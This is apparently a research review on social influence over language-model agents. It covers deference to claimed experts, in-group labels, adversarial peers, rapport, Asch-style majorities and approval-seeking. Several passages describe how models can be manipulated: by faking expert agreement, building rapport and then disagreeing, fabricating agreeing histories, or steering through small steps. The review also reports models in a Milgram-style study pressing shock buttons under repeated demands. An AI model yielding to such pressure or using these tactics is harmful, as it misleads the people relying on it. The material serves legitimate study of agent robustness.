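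Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the probabilities that Llama 3.3 assigned to "yes" and "no" on BoolQ. Nine mistaken experts moved the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) towards their answer by 7.97 on average, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. If the averaging model holds on this scale, the expert label had about 2.2 times the λw of the language-model label and 3.5 times that of the friend label. The comparison is rough, because Llama 3.3 may also have interpreted an expert's "no" as a firmer "no", which would change M. Counting changed answers can miss influence, because a shift of 2.31 multiplies the odds by about ten but leaves the answer the same if Llama 3.3 was nearly certain to begin with.

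In a second experiment, a human and another language model gave the tested models opposite answers. When the models changed their original answer, they switched to an expert human's answer 91% of the time on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. When the human was a friend, these figures fell to 40%, 38% and 28%, so the models more often sided with the other language model. Changes were rare even with an expert present, occurring in about 7% of cases on BoolQ and StrategyQA and 13% on ETHICS. One of the two sources always agreed with the model's original answer, which probably made it less likely to change.

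Some deference to experts is reasonable, because real experts who agree unanimously are right more than half the time, and nothing in the prompt indicated that these experts were less reliable. But the models had no evidence that the experts existed, and on BoolQ they were given a passage with the relevant facts. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that training may have taught the models to treat mentions of expertise as strong evidence, or to comply with cues that call for deference. In either case, anyone can get a model to give their claim some of the weight of real expert opinion by writing that an expert agrees with them.

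### Shared identity

A source's label can influence a model even when it gives no information about the source's competence. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) questions from nine tasks, along with the answers of seven peers who all chose the same wrong option. When the peers had no group labels, the models switched from the answer they gave alone to the peers' wrong answer in 13.3% of trials.

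The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled the peers as members of the same group or a different one. In one version, the groups were arbitrary and called Blue and Green. In another, the peers were either AI assistants, like the model, or humans. In the third, they belonged either to the model's own family or to the GPT family.

| Groups | Wrong peers in the model's group | Wrong peers in the other group |
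|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Neither the reduction for human peers nor the increase for peers of the same model family was statistically significant compared with the 13.3% baseline. The increase for the same family is significant when Llama-3.2-3B is excluded. This unusual model conformed in 40.8% of trials without labels and less often under every label.

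The colour groups provide the cleanest evidence, because a peer's colour has no bearing on whether it can do logic problems, and swapping the two colours gave nearly the same results. The two columns are best compared with each other, because the unlabelled baseline also lacks the sentence that tells the model about groups. Between them, an arbitrary colour made the models about four times as likely to adopt a wrong answer. The effect was larger in the human experiment that Soffer and colleagues adapted, where conformity to an obviously wrong answer was 58% with the participant's own group and 8% with the other.

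Models follow AI peers more than human peers here, but follow human experts most in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments. These results are compatible if models give a source little extra weight for being human and a lot for being an expert. Models also followed friends no more than other language models, and sided with the language models when the two directly conflicted. Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models did not discount human peers as they did other outsiders. Training may reward deference to people, or the models may already have assumed that the unlabelled participants in the baseline were human.

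The averaging model doesn't explain one of their results. In that model, adding an ally, a peer who gives the correct answer, can only reduce conformity, because the ally takes some attention away from the mistaken peers. But when the mistaken peers belonged to the model's own group and the ally belonged to the other, conformity rose from 16.7% without an ally to 21.4% with one. An ally from the model's own group made almost no difference. Either the models gave the outsider something like a negative weight, or the outsider's presence made the group boundary more prominent and increased the weight of everyone inside it. If a company runs agents from several vendors and one vendor's agents make a mistake, a correct objection from another vendor's model could strengthen that mistake.

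Most of these effects shrank when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the average differences between groups were no longer significant. Only the colour groups kept a small effect, with models conforming 8.0% of the time to their own group and 4.8% to the other. Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts also left no room for written reasoning, because they required a bare "yes" or "no". An agent that reasons before it acts may therefore be much less sensitive to labels than either study's headline figures suggest. Describing the peers as safety-aligned changed the overall level of conformity, but the models still favoured their own group.

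### Better arguments and longer ones

Real agents usually see more than a source's label and answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a representative agent that reads the answers and explanations of five peers and then decides alone. Some peers were adversaries, secretly instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. The questions came from BBQ, which tests for social bias; MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge; and MetaTool, which tests whether a model knows when it needs a tool and which one to use. Accuracy usually held up against one or two adversaries and fell sharply once they were a majority.

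The researchers also varied how capable the adversaries were. When the representative was Qwen2.5 7B and faced three adversaries running the same model, it answered 29.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Three adversaries running the larger Qwen2.5 14B reduced this to 22.6%. With the 14B model as representative, accuracy was also higher against the smaller adversaries (37.4%) than against adversaries of its own size (31.3%).

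Ko and colleagues call this perceived expertise, but the representative saw only an agent number on each message, not which model had written it. Any expertise it perceived came through the quality of the arguments, so the result reflects the content of the messages rather than their source. Capability was also not the only factor. Against both Qwen representatives on MMLU-Pro, adversaries running Qwen2.5 14B did more damage than those running GPT-4o, a generally stronger model. Arguments may be more persuasive to a model when they resemble its own writing.

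An agent should normally follow the better argument, and a more capable peer is normally more likely to be right. The adversaries used their ability to defend a wrong answer, so their greater capability no longer made them more likely to be right. This failure is different from deferring to a source because of its label. An agent that ignored argument quality to avoid it would lose most of the benefit of consulting anyone.

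Length is much weaker evidence that a message is right. A longer message can contain more reasons, but it can also repeat one reason several times. In another test, a single adversary expanded its explanation from one sentence to three paragraphs while the other four peers tried to answer correctly. The 14B representative's accuracy on BBQ questions with a clear answer in the text fell from 81.4% to 71.9% for gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% for race. In one such question, a man had just started counselling at a crisis centre and a woman there was an experienced therapist. Asked who provides counselling, the representative sided with one wordy adversary and said there was not enough information, although several peers had given the right answer in brief messages.

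Those ten-point drops are exceptions, because the length of a peer's message had little effect on the other tasks. On BBQ questions where the text left the answer open, the 14B representative lost almost nothing, and on MMLU-Pro and MetaTool both representatives lost less than three points. Ko and colleagues suggest that a wordy peer can be as disruptive as a larger group of adversaries, but in their data this holds only where both effects are small. On the BBQ questions with a clear answer, adding a second adversary with a one-sentence explanation lowered the 14B representative's score by 16 points for gender and 18 for race, much more than extra length did. The ten-point drops still suggest that the weight an agent gives a message may depend partly on its length.

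The last test changed the style of argument. The three adversaries either presented themselves as experienced and trustworthy experts, argued from logic and data, or appealed to emotion. None of these styles lowered the 7B representative's accuracy further, and some slightly improved it. For the 14B representative, claims of expertise and appeals to logic lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and all three styles lowered it on the open BBQ questions, by up to 7 points. The comparison probably understates the effect of claimed expertise, because some of the "neutral" adversaries were already allowed to invent authorities and misleading sources.

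The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and the representative usually had to answer without explaining its answer. Ko and colleagues repeated the headcount test with o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering, and found that a wrong majority still lowered its accuracy. They did not run the length, style or capability tests on o4-mini.

### Rapport and repeated pressure

An agent that works with the same people or programs for weeks has a history with each of them. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of such a history with a benchmark called KAIROS. Each model takes a quiz alongside other agents. Its context contains the questions and everyone's answers from earlier rounds, followed by a new question that the other agents have already answered. The researchers control how often the others agreed with the model in the earlier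 rounds, from never to always. They call this trust. The published version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, calls it rapport, which is a better word because the benchmark varies how often the others agreed with the model, not how often they were right.

KAIROS first records a model's answer to a question when it is alone, then sets the peers' answers to support or oppose that answer. If the model was right, opposing peers give the wrong option that the model found either most or least plausible.

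Peers swayed Qwen2.5 14B more when they had agreed with it before. When the model had been right and its peers backed the most plausible wrong option, it kept its answer 67.5% of the time if those peers had never agreed with it, and 54.0% of the time if they always had. When the peers backed the least plausible option, the figure fell from 73.6% to 51.2%. The model was therefore somewhat better at resisting the least plausible option than the most plausible one when the peers had never agreed with it, but not when they always had.

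A history of agreement can justify only some of this deference. Suppose the model answered 70% of the earlier questions correctly. A peer that always agreed with it was also right on 70% of them, while a peer that always disagreed was right on at most 30%, so it makes sense to give the first peer more weight. But perfect agreement can show only that a peer is as accurate as the model, not that it is more accurate. When the two later disagree, their records are equal, so the model should decide based on the question itself. If it adopts an option it finds highly implausible, it is giving the peer's past agreement more weight than it justifies.

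Rapport also helped the model accept correction. When Qwen2.5 14B had been wrong and its peers gave the right answer, it switched to that answer 67.1% of the time without rapport and 72.5% with it. This gain of about 5 points applies to questions the model had got wrong, and the losses of 14 and 22 points to questions it had got right, so the net effect depends on how often the model is right to begin with. The imbalance still favours someone who wants to mislead the model. Such a person could easily agree with an agent on many questions that don't matter, then disagree on one that does.

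Pressure from an authority can also build up over many turns. In a variation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 11 open-weight models played a teacher who had to press numbered buttons to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. Scripted software played the learner and the experimenter, who responded to refusals with up to five increasingly insistent demands. Most models reached or came close to the twelfth and last button, and many expressed distress along the way.

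This resembles the repeated averaging in which an unchanged message gains influence every round, but other explanations are at least as good. The conditions differed in whether the model's earlier comments stayed in its context, whether the final demand threatened to shut it down, and whether the software inserted button presses that the model had never chosen. No condition had someone of lower rank give the same orders, so the experiment cannot show how much the experimenter's authority mattered. The models may have continued the pattern of their own earlier actions. Some of the compliance also came from the software, which discarded refusals in the wrong format and asked again. The evidence here therefore does not measure how much of the attention an agent gives its manager is due to her being its manager. The closest evidence is the effect of the expert label, but that label indicates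 knowledge rather than a manager's authority to decide.

### Closeness

The friends in Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts are the closest example in these experiments of an endorser with a personal tie, and models gave them no more weight than they gave other language models. But the prompts most naturally read as referring to friends of the person asking, not of the model. Most research on closeness instead examines whether a tie between people in a situation changes a model's judgement of what someone should do.

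*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the study of witnesses to crimes, is the most detailed example. Its prompts cover assault, fraud and burglary at four levels of severity. When the models predicted what people would do, their average rate of reporting was around 0.5, far below the rates when they judged what was right or made their own decisions. Closeness to the wrongdoer lowered all three rates, but it lowered the predicted rate by far the most.

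The explanations changed along with the answers. In one prompt, someone's best friend is breaking into a house to steal valuables. When asked whether it is right to report the crime, o3-mini answered yes and said that personal relationships should not outweigh the duty to act. When asked whether people report it, o3-mini answered no and wrote about loyalty and betrayal. The researchers counted the words associated with different moral values in each answer. None of these words were associated with loyalty in the first answer, compared with two thirds in the second.

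The researchers regard this gap between the models' predictions and decisions as a fault. The models can predict that loyalty will matter to people, yet ignore it when they decide, so their advice may seem detached from how people actually live. There is also a cultural objection. In many traditions, including some in East and South Asia, a person's duties depend on their role and relationships, so a model that consistently gives loyalty little weight implicitly takes a side. The researchers don't claim that models should copy their own predictions of human behaviour, and they warn against training every model towards a single answer.

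The case against them is that this rigidity protects people from favouritism. The fact that many people would cover for a brother gives a model no reason to do the same. Someone beaten badly enough to need hospital care has the same claim to protection whether the attacker was the witness's brother or a stranger. If an agent lowered its standards for people with close ties, anyone who could establish or fake such a tie would benefit. This argument is strongest for serious crimes. In the study's mildest assault, someone shoves another person in a hallway during an argument, and a witness who talks to his brother about it instead of reporting him has not obviously done wrong.

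The evidence for rigidity is also weaker than it looks. The prompts describe the wrongdoer as the witness's friend or relative (for example, "their best friend") but then ask what "you" would do. A model could reasonably assume it is an outsider with no ties to anyone involved, and so no loyalty to weigh. The check on the predictions of human behaviour has a similar weakness. Four annotators judged whether the wrongdoing in 80 of the scenarios should be reported, not whether people would report it.

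Models respond when a scenario gives them a personal tie to the people affected. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas that set a moral rule against some benefit from breaking it. In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They changed one feature at a time by spelling out the benefits, describing the suffering more vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family". Each kind of change made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

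On average, the models shifted most when the prompt spelled out the benefits and least when it brought in family. A survey of 132 people, covering 20 of the dilemmas, found the opposite order. Bringing in family raised people's preference for breaking the rule by 12.2 points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and explicit benefits by 8.3. The survey was small, and the order varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, responded more to emotion and family than to benefits. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models tended to shift less than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

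Models that rarely broke rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much, on average, as models that often did. An evaluation that presents each dilemma once, with strangers in it, would therefore not show how a model responds to closeness.

Sauter and Schirmer suggest that the right level of sensitivity may depend on the system's role. A legal system might need to apply rules strictly, while a personal assistant might need to reflect its user's attachments. The furniture maker's agent does some of both jobs, because it works for the firm and also tells customers things they cannot check. These dilemmas, however, concern ties to the people an action would help or harm. To test closeness to an endorser, an experimenter would have to keep those people the same and change only whether the advice to put loyalty first came from a long-standing colleague or a stranger.

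## How models respond to majorities, and how much of the response is social

A majority can influence an agent in several ways at once. If six colleagues contradict an agent and it changes its answer, the cause may be that they are its colleagues, that there are six of them, that its context now contains the other answer six times, or that someone asked it to answer again. Most experiments on conformity (moving towards the position others express) change all of these together. Recent experiments separate them, and on factual questions the repeated answer accounts for much more of the change than the speakers do.

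### Asch's experiments with people

Nearly all of this work copies a design by the social psychologist Solomon Asch. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) tested 123 male students at three colleges. Each student joined a group of what looked like fellow volunteers but were confederates working with the experimenter. On each trial, the group members said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth, with the real participant answering second to last. The task was easy because the wrong lines were off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. On 12 of the 18 trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer.

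Participants gave a wrong answer on 36.8% of those 12 trials, compared with 0.7% for a control group of 37 students who wrote down their answers alone. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* reports 32% for the original 1951 study. Both rates are about a third, and the difference is too small to need an explanation, since the three colleges in the 1956 report ranged from 33.4% to 43.0% without differing significantly from one another.

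That figure is a share of answers, not of people. In the 1956 data, 24% of participants never gave a wrong answer under pressure, and 5% gave one on all 12 trials. Textbooks tend to report only the yielding. In a review of 20 textbooks, described in an article from the British Psychological Society, 16 mentioned the 75% of participants who yielded at least once and none mentioned the 95% who resisted at least once.

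*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports how people's error rates changed with the size of the majority opposing them. They erred on 3.6% of trials with one opponent, 13.6% with two, and 31.8% with three. Larger majorities made little further difference, with error rates of 37.1% for seven opponents and 31.2% for fifteen.

Unanimity mattered much more. When one other person gave correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell when the dissenter was wrong. In one version, the majority chose a moderately wrong line and one dissenter always chose the worst line. Participants then erred on only 9% of trials, even though nobody else gave the correct answer. But if an ally who had answered correctly joined the majority after six trials, participants then conformed about as often as people who had faced a unanimous majority throughout.

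According to FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter from an open-research teaching project, Franzen and Mader replicated the basic result in 2023 with 210 participants, each facing five confederates. Participants erred on 33% of the critical trials, or 25% if they could earn money for correct answers. They also conformed 38% of the time on political statements, which had no correct answer.

### Majorities and frontier models

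Early studies of language models found a similar pattern. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models gave more wrong answers as the number of unanimous participants in the prompt grew. When the participants' answers varied, adding more participants had little effect on Llama 3 8B, which fits Asch's finding about unanimity. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) summarises a related result from BenchForm, a 2025 benchmark in which larger majorities and longer interactions increased conformity on reasoning tasks. The models in these studies are now old, and each study counted the questions on which a model changed its answer, which can miss a large change in how strongly the model leans towards one answer.

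*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) measured how strongly models lean toward particular answers. In October 2026, the researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Outsiders cannot see the probabilities these models assign to their answers, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question 100 times in separate conversations.

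Each model had to fill the blank in a sentence, such as one about hikers who endured a gruelling climb because they had heard about a certain kind of view at the top. It first answered freely 100 times, and any word in at least 5% of its answers counted as preferred. The researchers also generated words that the model had never used, at three distances in meaning from its favourite. They then gave the model a multiple-choice question containing two of these words and two fillers, first alone and then with the reported answers of one, two, five or ten other participants. The participants always chose whichever word of the pair the model had chosen less often alone. The measure of conformity is the percentage-point increase in how often the model chose that word.

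Averaged over models and sentences, ten participants produced these increases when the alternative was the model's favourite word:

| What the participants chose | Increase |
|---|---|
| Another word the model itself had used | 49 points |
| An unused word with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| An unused word with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| An unused word with a very different meaning | 0 points |

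When GPT-6 Sol answered the question about the hikers alone, it chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular" every time. It chose "spectacular" in 9% of trials when one participant favoured it and in 99% when two did. Ten participants favouring "astonishing" had no effect, and neither did ten favouring "obstructed".

This is what the averaging model of opinion change predicts for small margins. A model that sometimes writes "spectacular" unprompted needs only a small shift to prefer that word. The result also limits the comparison with Asch. His confederates were plainly wrong, and some participants followed them even when the error was seven inches. The frontier models almost never followed a majority to a word that clashed with the sentence. When they switched, it was usually from one acceptable word to another, which left the sentence no worse.

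Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call movement towards preferred words informational influence, reasoning that the group settles an uncertainty the model already had. They call movement towards unused words closer to normative influence. They add that these are only names for the two settings, and the second name is a poor fit, since a model that had not thought of "astonishing" might accept it as a good suggestion without seeking anyone's approval.

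Conformity grew as the number of participants rose from one to five, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. The researchers don't explain this, but at least two things could contribute. On some questions, conformity had already reached its maximum with five participants. For example, GPT-6 Sol chose "isolation" over "loneliness" 41% of the time alone and 100% of the time with five participants. Each extra participant may also add less than the one before. If a model divides its attention equally among the participants and its own reading of the sentence, the participants' combined share is 1/2 with one participant, 5/6 with five and 10/11 with ten, so the last five add less than a quarter of what the previous four did.

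Neither explanation allows for a decline, but GPT-6 Sol's average conformity fell when the number of participants rose from five to ten, for every kind of pair in which it had conformed at all. In a sentence about a surgeon, it switched from "composed" to "collected" in 60% of trials with five participants and 10% of trials with ten. Ten identical answers may look less independent than five, but no experiment has tested that explanation on these models.

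The researchers suggest that someone could steer a model through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents. Their data make this credible but don't test it, because every trial was a new conversation. When the choice was between a close synonym and a looser one, the models moved an average of 43 points towards whichever one the participants backed. They moved only 24 points towards the looser synonym when the alternative was their favourite word. Moving a model to the close synonym first, and then to the looser one, might therefore work better than trying to move it straight to the looser one.

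Every group prompt in the study attributed its answers to participants. The results show that frontier models respond to reported majorities, but not whether they would have responded as strongly if the same words had not been attributed to anyone.

### Removing the speaker

Hu and Qu (2026) ran that control on smaller models in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They tested six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions. Each model answered a question, read six lines that all gave the wrong answer it had found most plausible, and answered again. Some prompts attributed the lines to numbered people, some to named people who spoke conversationally, and some to a panel of expert professors. In the control, the lines stated the answer without attributing it to anyone. A further baseline gave no answer and only asked the model to double-check.

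The table converts their percentages to changes per 1,000 answers that were correct to begin with.

| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers changed to wrong ones | Difference from unattributed lines |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 103 | −562 |
| Unattributed lines | 665 | 0 |
| Lines from numbered people | 574 | −91 |
| Lines from named, conversational people | 668 | +3 |
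| Lines from a panel of expert professors | 794 | +129 |
| Lines from a retrieved reference | 804 | +139 |

Models changed their answers 794 times with the expert panel and 665 times when the text was repeated with no speaker. The difference is 129 changes, or 16% of the panel's total, but an experimenter who tested only the panel might attribute all 794 to deference to experts. Of the 665, 103 would have happened if someone had merely asked the model to check its answer, and the repeated text accounts for the other 562. When the answer was attributed to numbered people, models adopted it 57.4% of the time, slightly less often than when it had no speaker. Without that comparison, the rate could be mistaken for strong peer pressure.

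The expert effect looks larger when measured only against the answers that could still change. Unattributed lines left 335 of the 1,000 answers unchanged, and the panel added 129 changes, or 39% of that remainder. The effect also varied between models, with the panel adding 29.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Attributing the lines to numbered people raised the rate of changed answers for Llama and Gemma 2 but lowered it by 31 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Most of the panel's effect came from the sentence introducing a panel of professors. On questions where the models had been less than 90% confident, writing "Expert" before each line added 1.9 points, and introducing the panel added another 8.8.

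Hu and Qu's control removes the named speaker but not the user, who presumably put the text in the prompt. A model trained to satisfy users may defer to the text for that reason. But when the same wrong answer appeared as part of a corrupted log, where any remaining social signal is hard to identify, the models still changed 67.7% of their correct answers. When the six lines gave an option that did not exist, the rate fell to 15.2%, so the models were not just reacting to an interruption. In a separate test on two of the models, describing the text as an unrelated random string lowered the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%. Hu and Qu interpret this to mean that models treat a repeated answer as evidence, and that a description of the source makes that evidence look stronger or weaker. If they are right, most of the effect is informational.

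Another of their checks is weaker than it looks. When they hid the answer options from two of the models, unattributed lines changed 75.4% of correct answers, which they cite as a sign that the effect does not depend on multiple choice. But a plain request to answer again changed about 49%, only 26.5 points fewer, so the repeated text accounts for a much smaller share of the changes than in the main experiment. The expert panel added just 2.1 points in this setting.

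Hu and Qu also compared repeating one unattributed statement with attributing the same statement to several named people. In the two models they tested, one unattributed statement changed 91.6% of correct answers, and one named speaker changed 51.3%. With six copies or six speakers, the rates were 74.7% and 62.7%. Six copies had less effect than one, much as GPT-6 Sol conformed less to ten participants than to five, but they still changed more answers than six named speakers did. So if an agent gives way when six colleagues make the same claim, this does not show that it counted six independent opinions.

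Asking a model for its reasons would not settle how much of the response is social, either. When unattributed lines led models to change their answers, their explanations cited the content of the question 95% of the time and acknowledged that something had made them reconsider only 1.4% of the time. The models were also confident in their new wrong answers, with an average probability of 0.92.

None of the six models is close to the frontier, and susceptibility rose with size within the Qwen family but not across families. The 66.5% rate cannot be subtracted from Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's figures because those come from other models and a different task. In their test, ten participants failed to move any model towards a very different word, which suggests that frontier models are less likely to accept a bare assertion that conflicts with the question. Measuring how much of those models'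 remaining conformity is social would require repeating the sentence test without the participants.

### Answers that change without anyone's help

In Hu and Qu's experiment, the request to double-check changed about a tenth of the correct answers. Answers can be much less stable in debates between models, where several agents answer a question and then reconsider. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five GPT-4o agents answering academic questions. It used 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, which gave 5,200 first answers. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

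Agents that reconsidered alone changed 37% of their answers. Hao and colleagues counted a change as strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but adopted another agent's answer after seeing it. This sorts the 5,200 cases as follows:

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 960 |
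| Adopted a peer's answer only after also seeing the reasoning | 487 |
| Never changed | 1,687 |
| Other patterns | 143 |

The 960 cases are 29.3% of the answers that were stable when agents answered alone. A simpler study would have counted all 2,436 answers that changed after agents saw their peers' answers, two and a half times as many.

Even 29.3% is probably too high. Each agent reconsidered alone only once, and GPT-4o's answers vary between identical requests. On another set of questions, three identical first attempts gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. Some agents that kept their answer alone might therefore have changed it on a second try, and a few of those changes would have matched a peer's answer by chance. Hao and colleagues also didn't test showing the peers' answers without attributing them to peers, so their control removes the effect of asking again but not the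 effect of the text, whereas Hu and Qu's removes both. Models also differ in how often they change answers without seeing any peers. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. A raw rate of changed answers would therefore make Qwen3-Plus look far more conformist, regardless of how it responded to other agents.

Hao and colleagues also classified changes by whether they helped. Of the 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Nearly half of the agents that were wrong and stable had no peer with the right answer, so following the group could not have helped them. When at least one peer was correct, agents were about 9 percentage points more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one, after adjusting for how many peers had supported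 their first answer.

These gains did not improve the group's decisions. The five agents' majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions, both after they reconsidered alone and after they read each other's reasoning. The discussion changed many individual answers and used 57% more text.

### The case for approval-seeking

If most conformity on factual questions is a response to repeated text, models might have no tendency to go along with others to gain acceptance. Bito and colleagues tested this with a question of preference instead of fact. Their prompts put a model in a meeting of 20 people who must vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The researchers gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several other attendees preferred the other. They ran each version of the prompt 120 times and measured how often the model voted with those attendees.

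The main comparison had a control that most conformity experiments lack. Its prompts differed in one sentence, which described either a secret ballot or a named ballot in which everyone would see how the model had voted. A difference in votes between the two versions is hard to explain as a response to evidence, because whether people can see a vote has no bearing on which fruit looks better. It is also hard to explain as a response to repeated text, because both versions report the same opinions.

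Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 barely responded to the names, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to either. Most of the models also conformed more when the others were regular team members they would keep working with than when they were temporary collaborators they would never meet again. Llama 3.1 70B couldn't conform any more than it did, because it already voted with the others every time under a named ballot.

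The line-matching experiment by Deutsch and Gerard allows a similar comparison with people. Participants behind partitions still made 5.92 errors on average, against 7.08 face to face, so most of the influence remained without an audience. Some participants had not realised that their answers were anonymous, and the average behind partitions might have been lower if they had. Offering theatre tickets as a group prize had a much larger effect, possibly because participants felt a duty to their group. Seven of the 15 people who could win the tickets mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, and none did in the condition without a prize.

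Bito and colleagues conclude that models show normative conformity. Their results establish that some models respond to cues about audiences, evaluation and future contact, but this doesn't require a wish for approval. The prompt describes a workplace meeting in which the model's vote will appear in its performance review. A model that has learned from human writing how employees behave in meetings might produce the expected vote without any such wish. The stakes were also trivial, and the prompt supplied the model's preference. Giving way to coworkers over a piece of fruit is ordinary politeness, and a model that did so might still refuse to give way over honesty.

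*In Search of Machine Normativity* (November 2026) raises a different objection by distinguishing conformity from a norm, which other members of a community maintain through their own behaviour. In a scripted vote, nobody can reward or punish the model for dissenting. The paper proposes putting models in real groups whose members can, then checking whether different groups settle on different norms. If every group settled on the same norms, the cause would more likely be a bias already built into the models. Part of that bias may predate the training that makes models follow instructions. In the 2024 experiments, this training sharply reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which suggests that the models had already learned to conform from human text.

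Bito and colleagues also looked for the two kinds of influence inside Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded how the model's internal activity changed when the ballot went from anonymous to named, and when the others had better information about the room. The two changes pointed in different directions in the early layers and became similar only near the output. This fits the idea that the two kinds of conformity work differently. But one prompt had sentences about names and the other had sentences about wall colour and lighting, which would produce different activity whatever the model's reasons for conforming.

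Their last experiments suggest how a source could gain standing. Some prompts included a record of past meetings in which one participant spoke first, others agreed, and the group adopted the first speaker's proposal. Four of the six models were then more likely to follow this participant's opinion about the fruit than the same opinion from someone not in the record. The record contained no evidence that the earlier proposals had turned out well, and an attacker could fake such a history with a few accounts that agree with each other. The researchers also gave a new participant the same shirt colour as the influential one. Three models followed the new participant more often, one followed less often, and two did not follow at all, which is weak evidence that status can spread through an irrelevant feature.

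### What a relationship adds

To show that an agent defers to its manager or a friend, an experiment needs to compare that person's statement with the same statement given without a source. Otherwise, the experimenter cannot tell whether the relationship increased the message's influence, reduced it or had no effect. The comparisons between labels in earlier studies are mostly still valid, because they kept the answer fixed and changed only the source. Bajaj and Tiganj's models gave experts more weight than friends, and Soffer and colleagues' models followed their own colour group more than the other one. But neither result shows that friends or fellow group members had more influence than an unattributed statement would have had. In Hu and Qu's study, statements attributed to numbered people had less influence than unattributed ones.

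A small social effect can still decide which value comes first. In the averaging model's furniture maker example, suppose the agent favours honesty by a margin of 0.20 and receives a message that favours loyalty by 0.80. The margin then falls by exactly λw, the share of the agent's new position that comes from the message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this share is 0.15 if the message has no author and 0.22 if it comes from the manager. The unattributed message leaves honesty ahead by 0.05, while the manager's message puts loyalty ahead by 0.02. The manager's authority adds less than a third of the total shift, but the order would not have reversed without it. If the unattributed message had a share of 0.21, it would have reversed the order by itself, and a reversal after the manager's message would not have shown that her authority had any effect.

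There is little direct evidence on the effect of personal ties. In Asch's 1956 experiment, students at one of the three colleges often faced a majority that included their friends. They erred on 33.4% of trials, the lowest rate of the three, though Asch thought they felt the conflict most deeply. He had not controlled how well people knew each other, and this college also taught its students to value independence, so the result is weak evidence about friendship. The nearest equivalent for models is the regular team members in Bito and colleagues' study, but the prompt combined a shared past with expected future contact. A shared past might give a model reason to trust its colleagues' judgement, and expecting future contact gives it a separate reason to keep them happy.

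An experiment could separate these effects for the furniture maker's agent. The agent would receive the same sentence about loyalty with no author, from a stranger, or from the manager. A fourth version would only ask it to reconsider. Half of the trials would add that the manager will read the reply, and half that she won't. If the manager's message had more influence than the stranger's even when she wouldn't read the reply, the agent would be treating her position as evidence or as authority. If it had more influence only when she would read the reply, the agent would be behaving as though it wanted her approval, and anyone who convinced it that she was watching could cause the same change.

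## Whether values change places, or only answers change

Most experiments on conformity count changed answers to factual questions, or changed choices between words or pieces of fruit. Reversing the order of an agent's values is a different and more serious change. Suppose the furniture maker's manager writes that loyalty comes first, and the agent then sends the customer an evasive reply about her late table. The agent may have treated the message as an order and changed only that reply. It may endorse loyalty more strongly than before but still rank honesty higher. Or it may now rank loyalty above honesty, and that ranking may or may not last once the message is gone.

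| What may have changed | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| One answer | Ask the same question with and without the message |
| The score for a value | Ask several questions about that value and grade the answers |
| The ranking of two values | Present many choices in which the two values conflict |
| The ranking, lastingly | Remove the message and present the conflicts again |

One of these changes can happen without the others. The friend who switched from car sharing to driving changed his choice while safety stayed his first value. Values can also change places while the choice stays the same. If the agent's weights go from 0.40 for honesty and 0.35 for loyalty to 0.36 and 0.39, with profit staying at 0.25, loyalty now ranks above honesty. But if the agent rates a frank reply 9 for honesty, 4 for loyalty and 6 for profit, and an evasive reply 2, 8 and 4, the frank reply still scores higher,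 by 6.30 to 4.84. Someone who read only the agent's mail would not notice that its priorities had changed.

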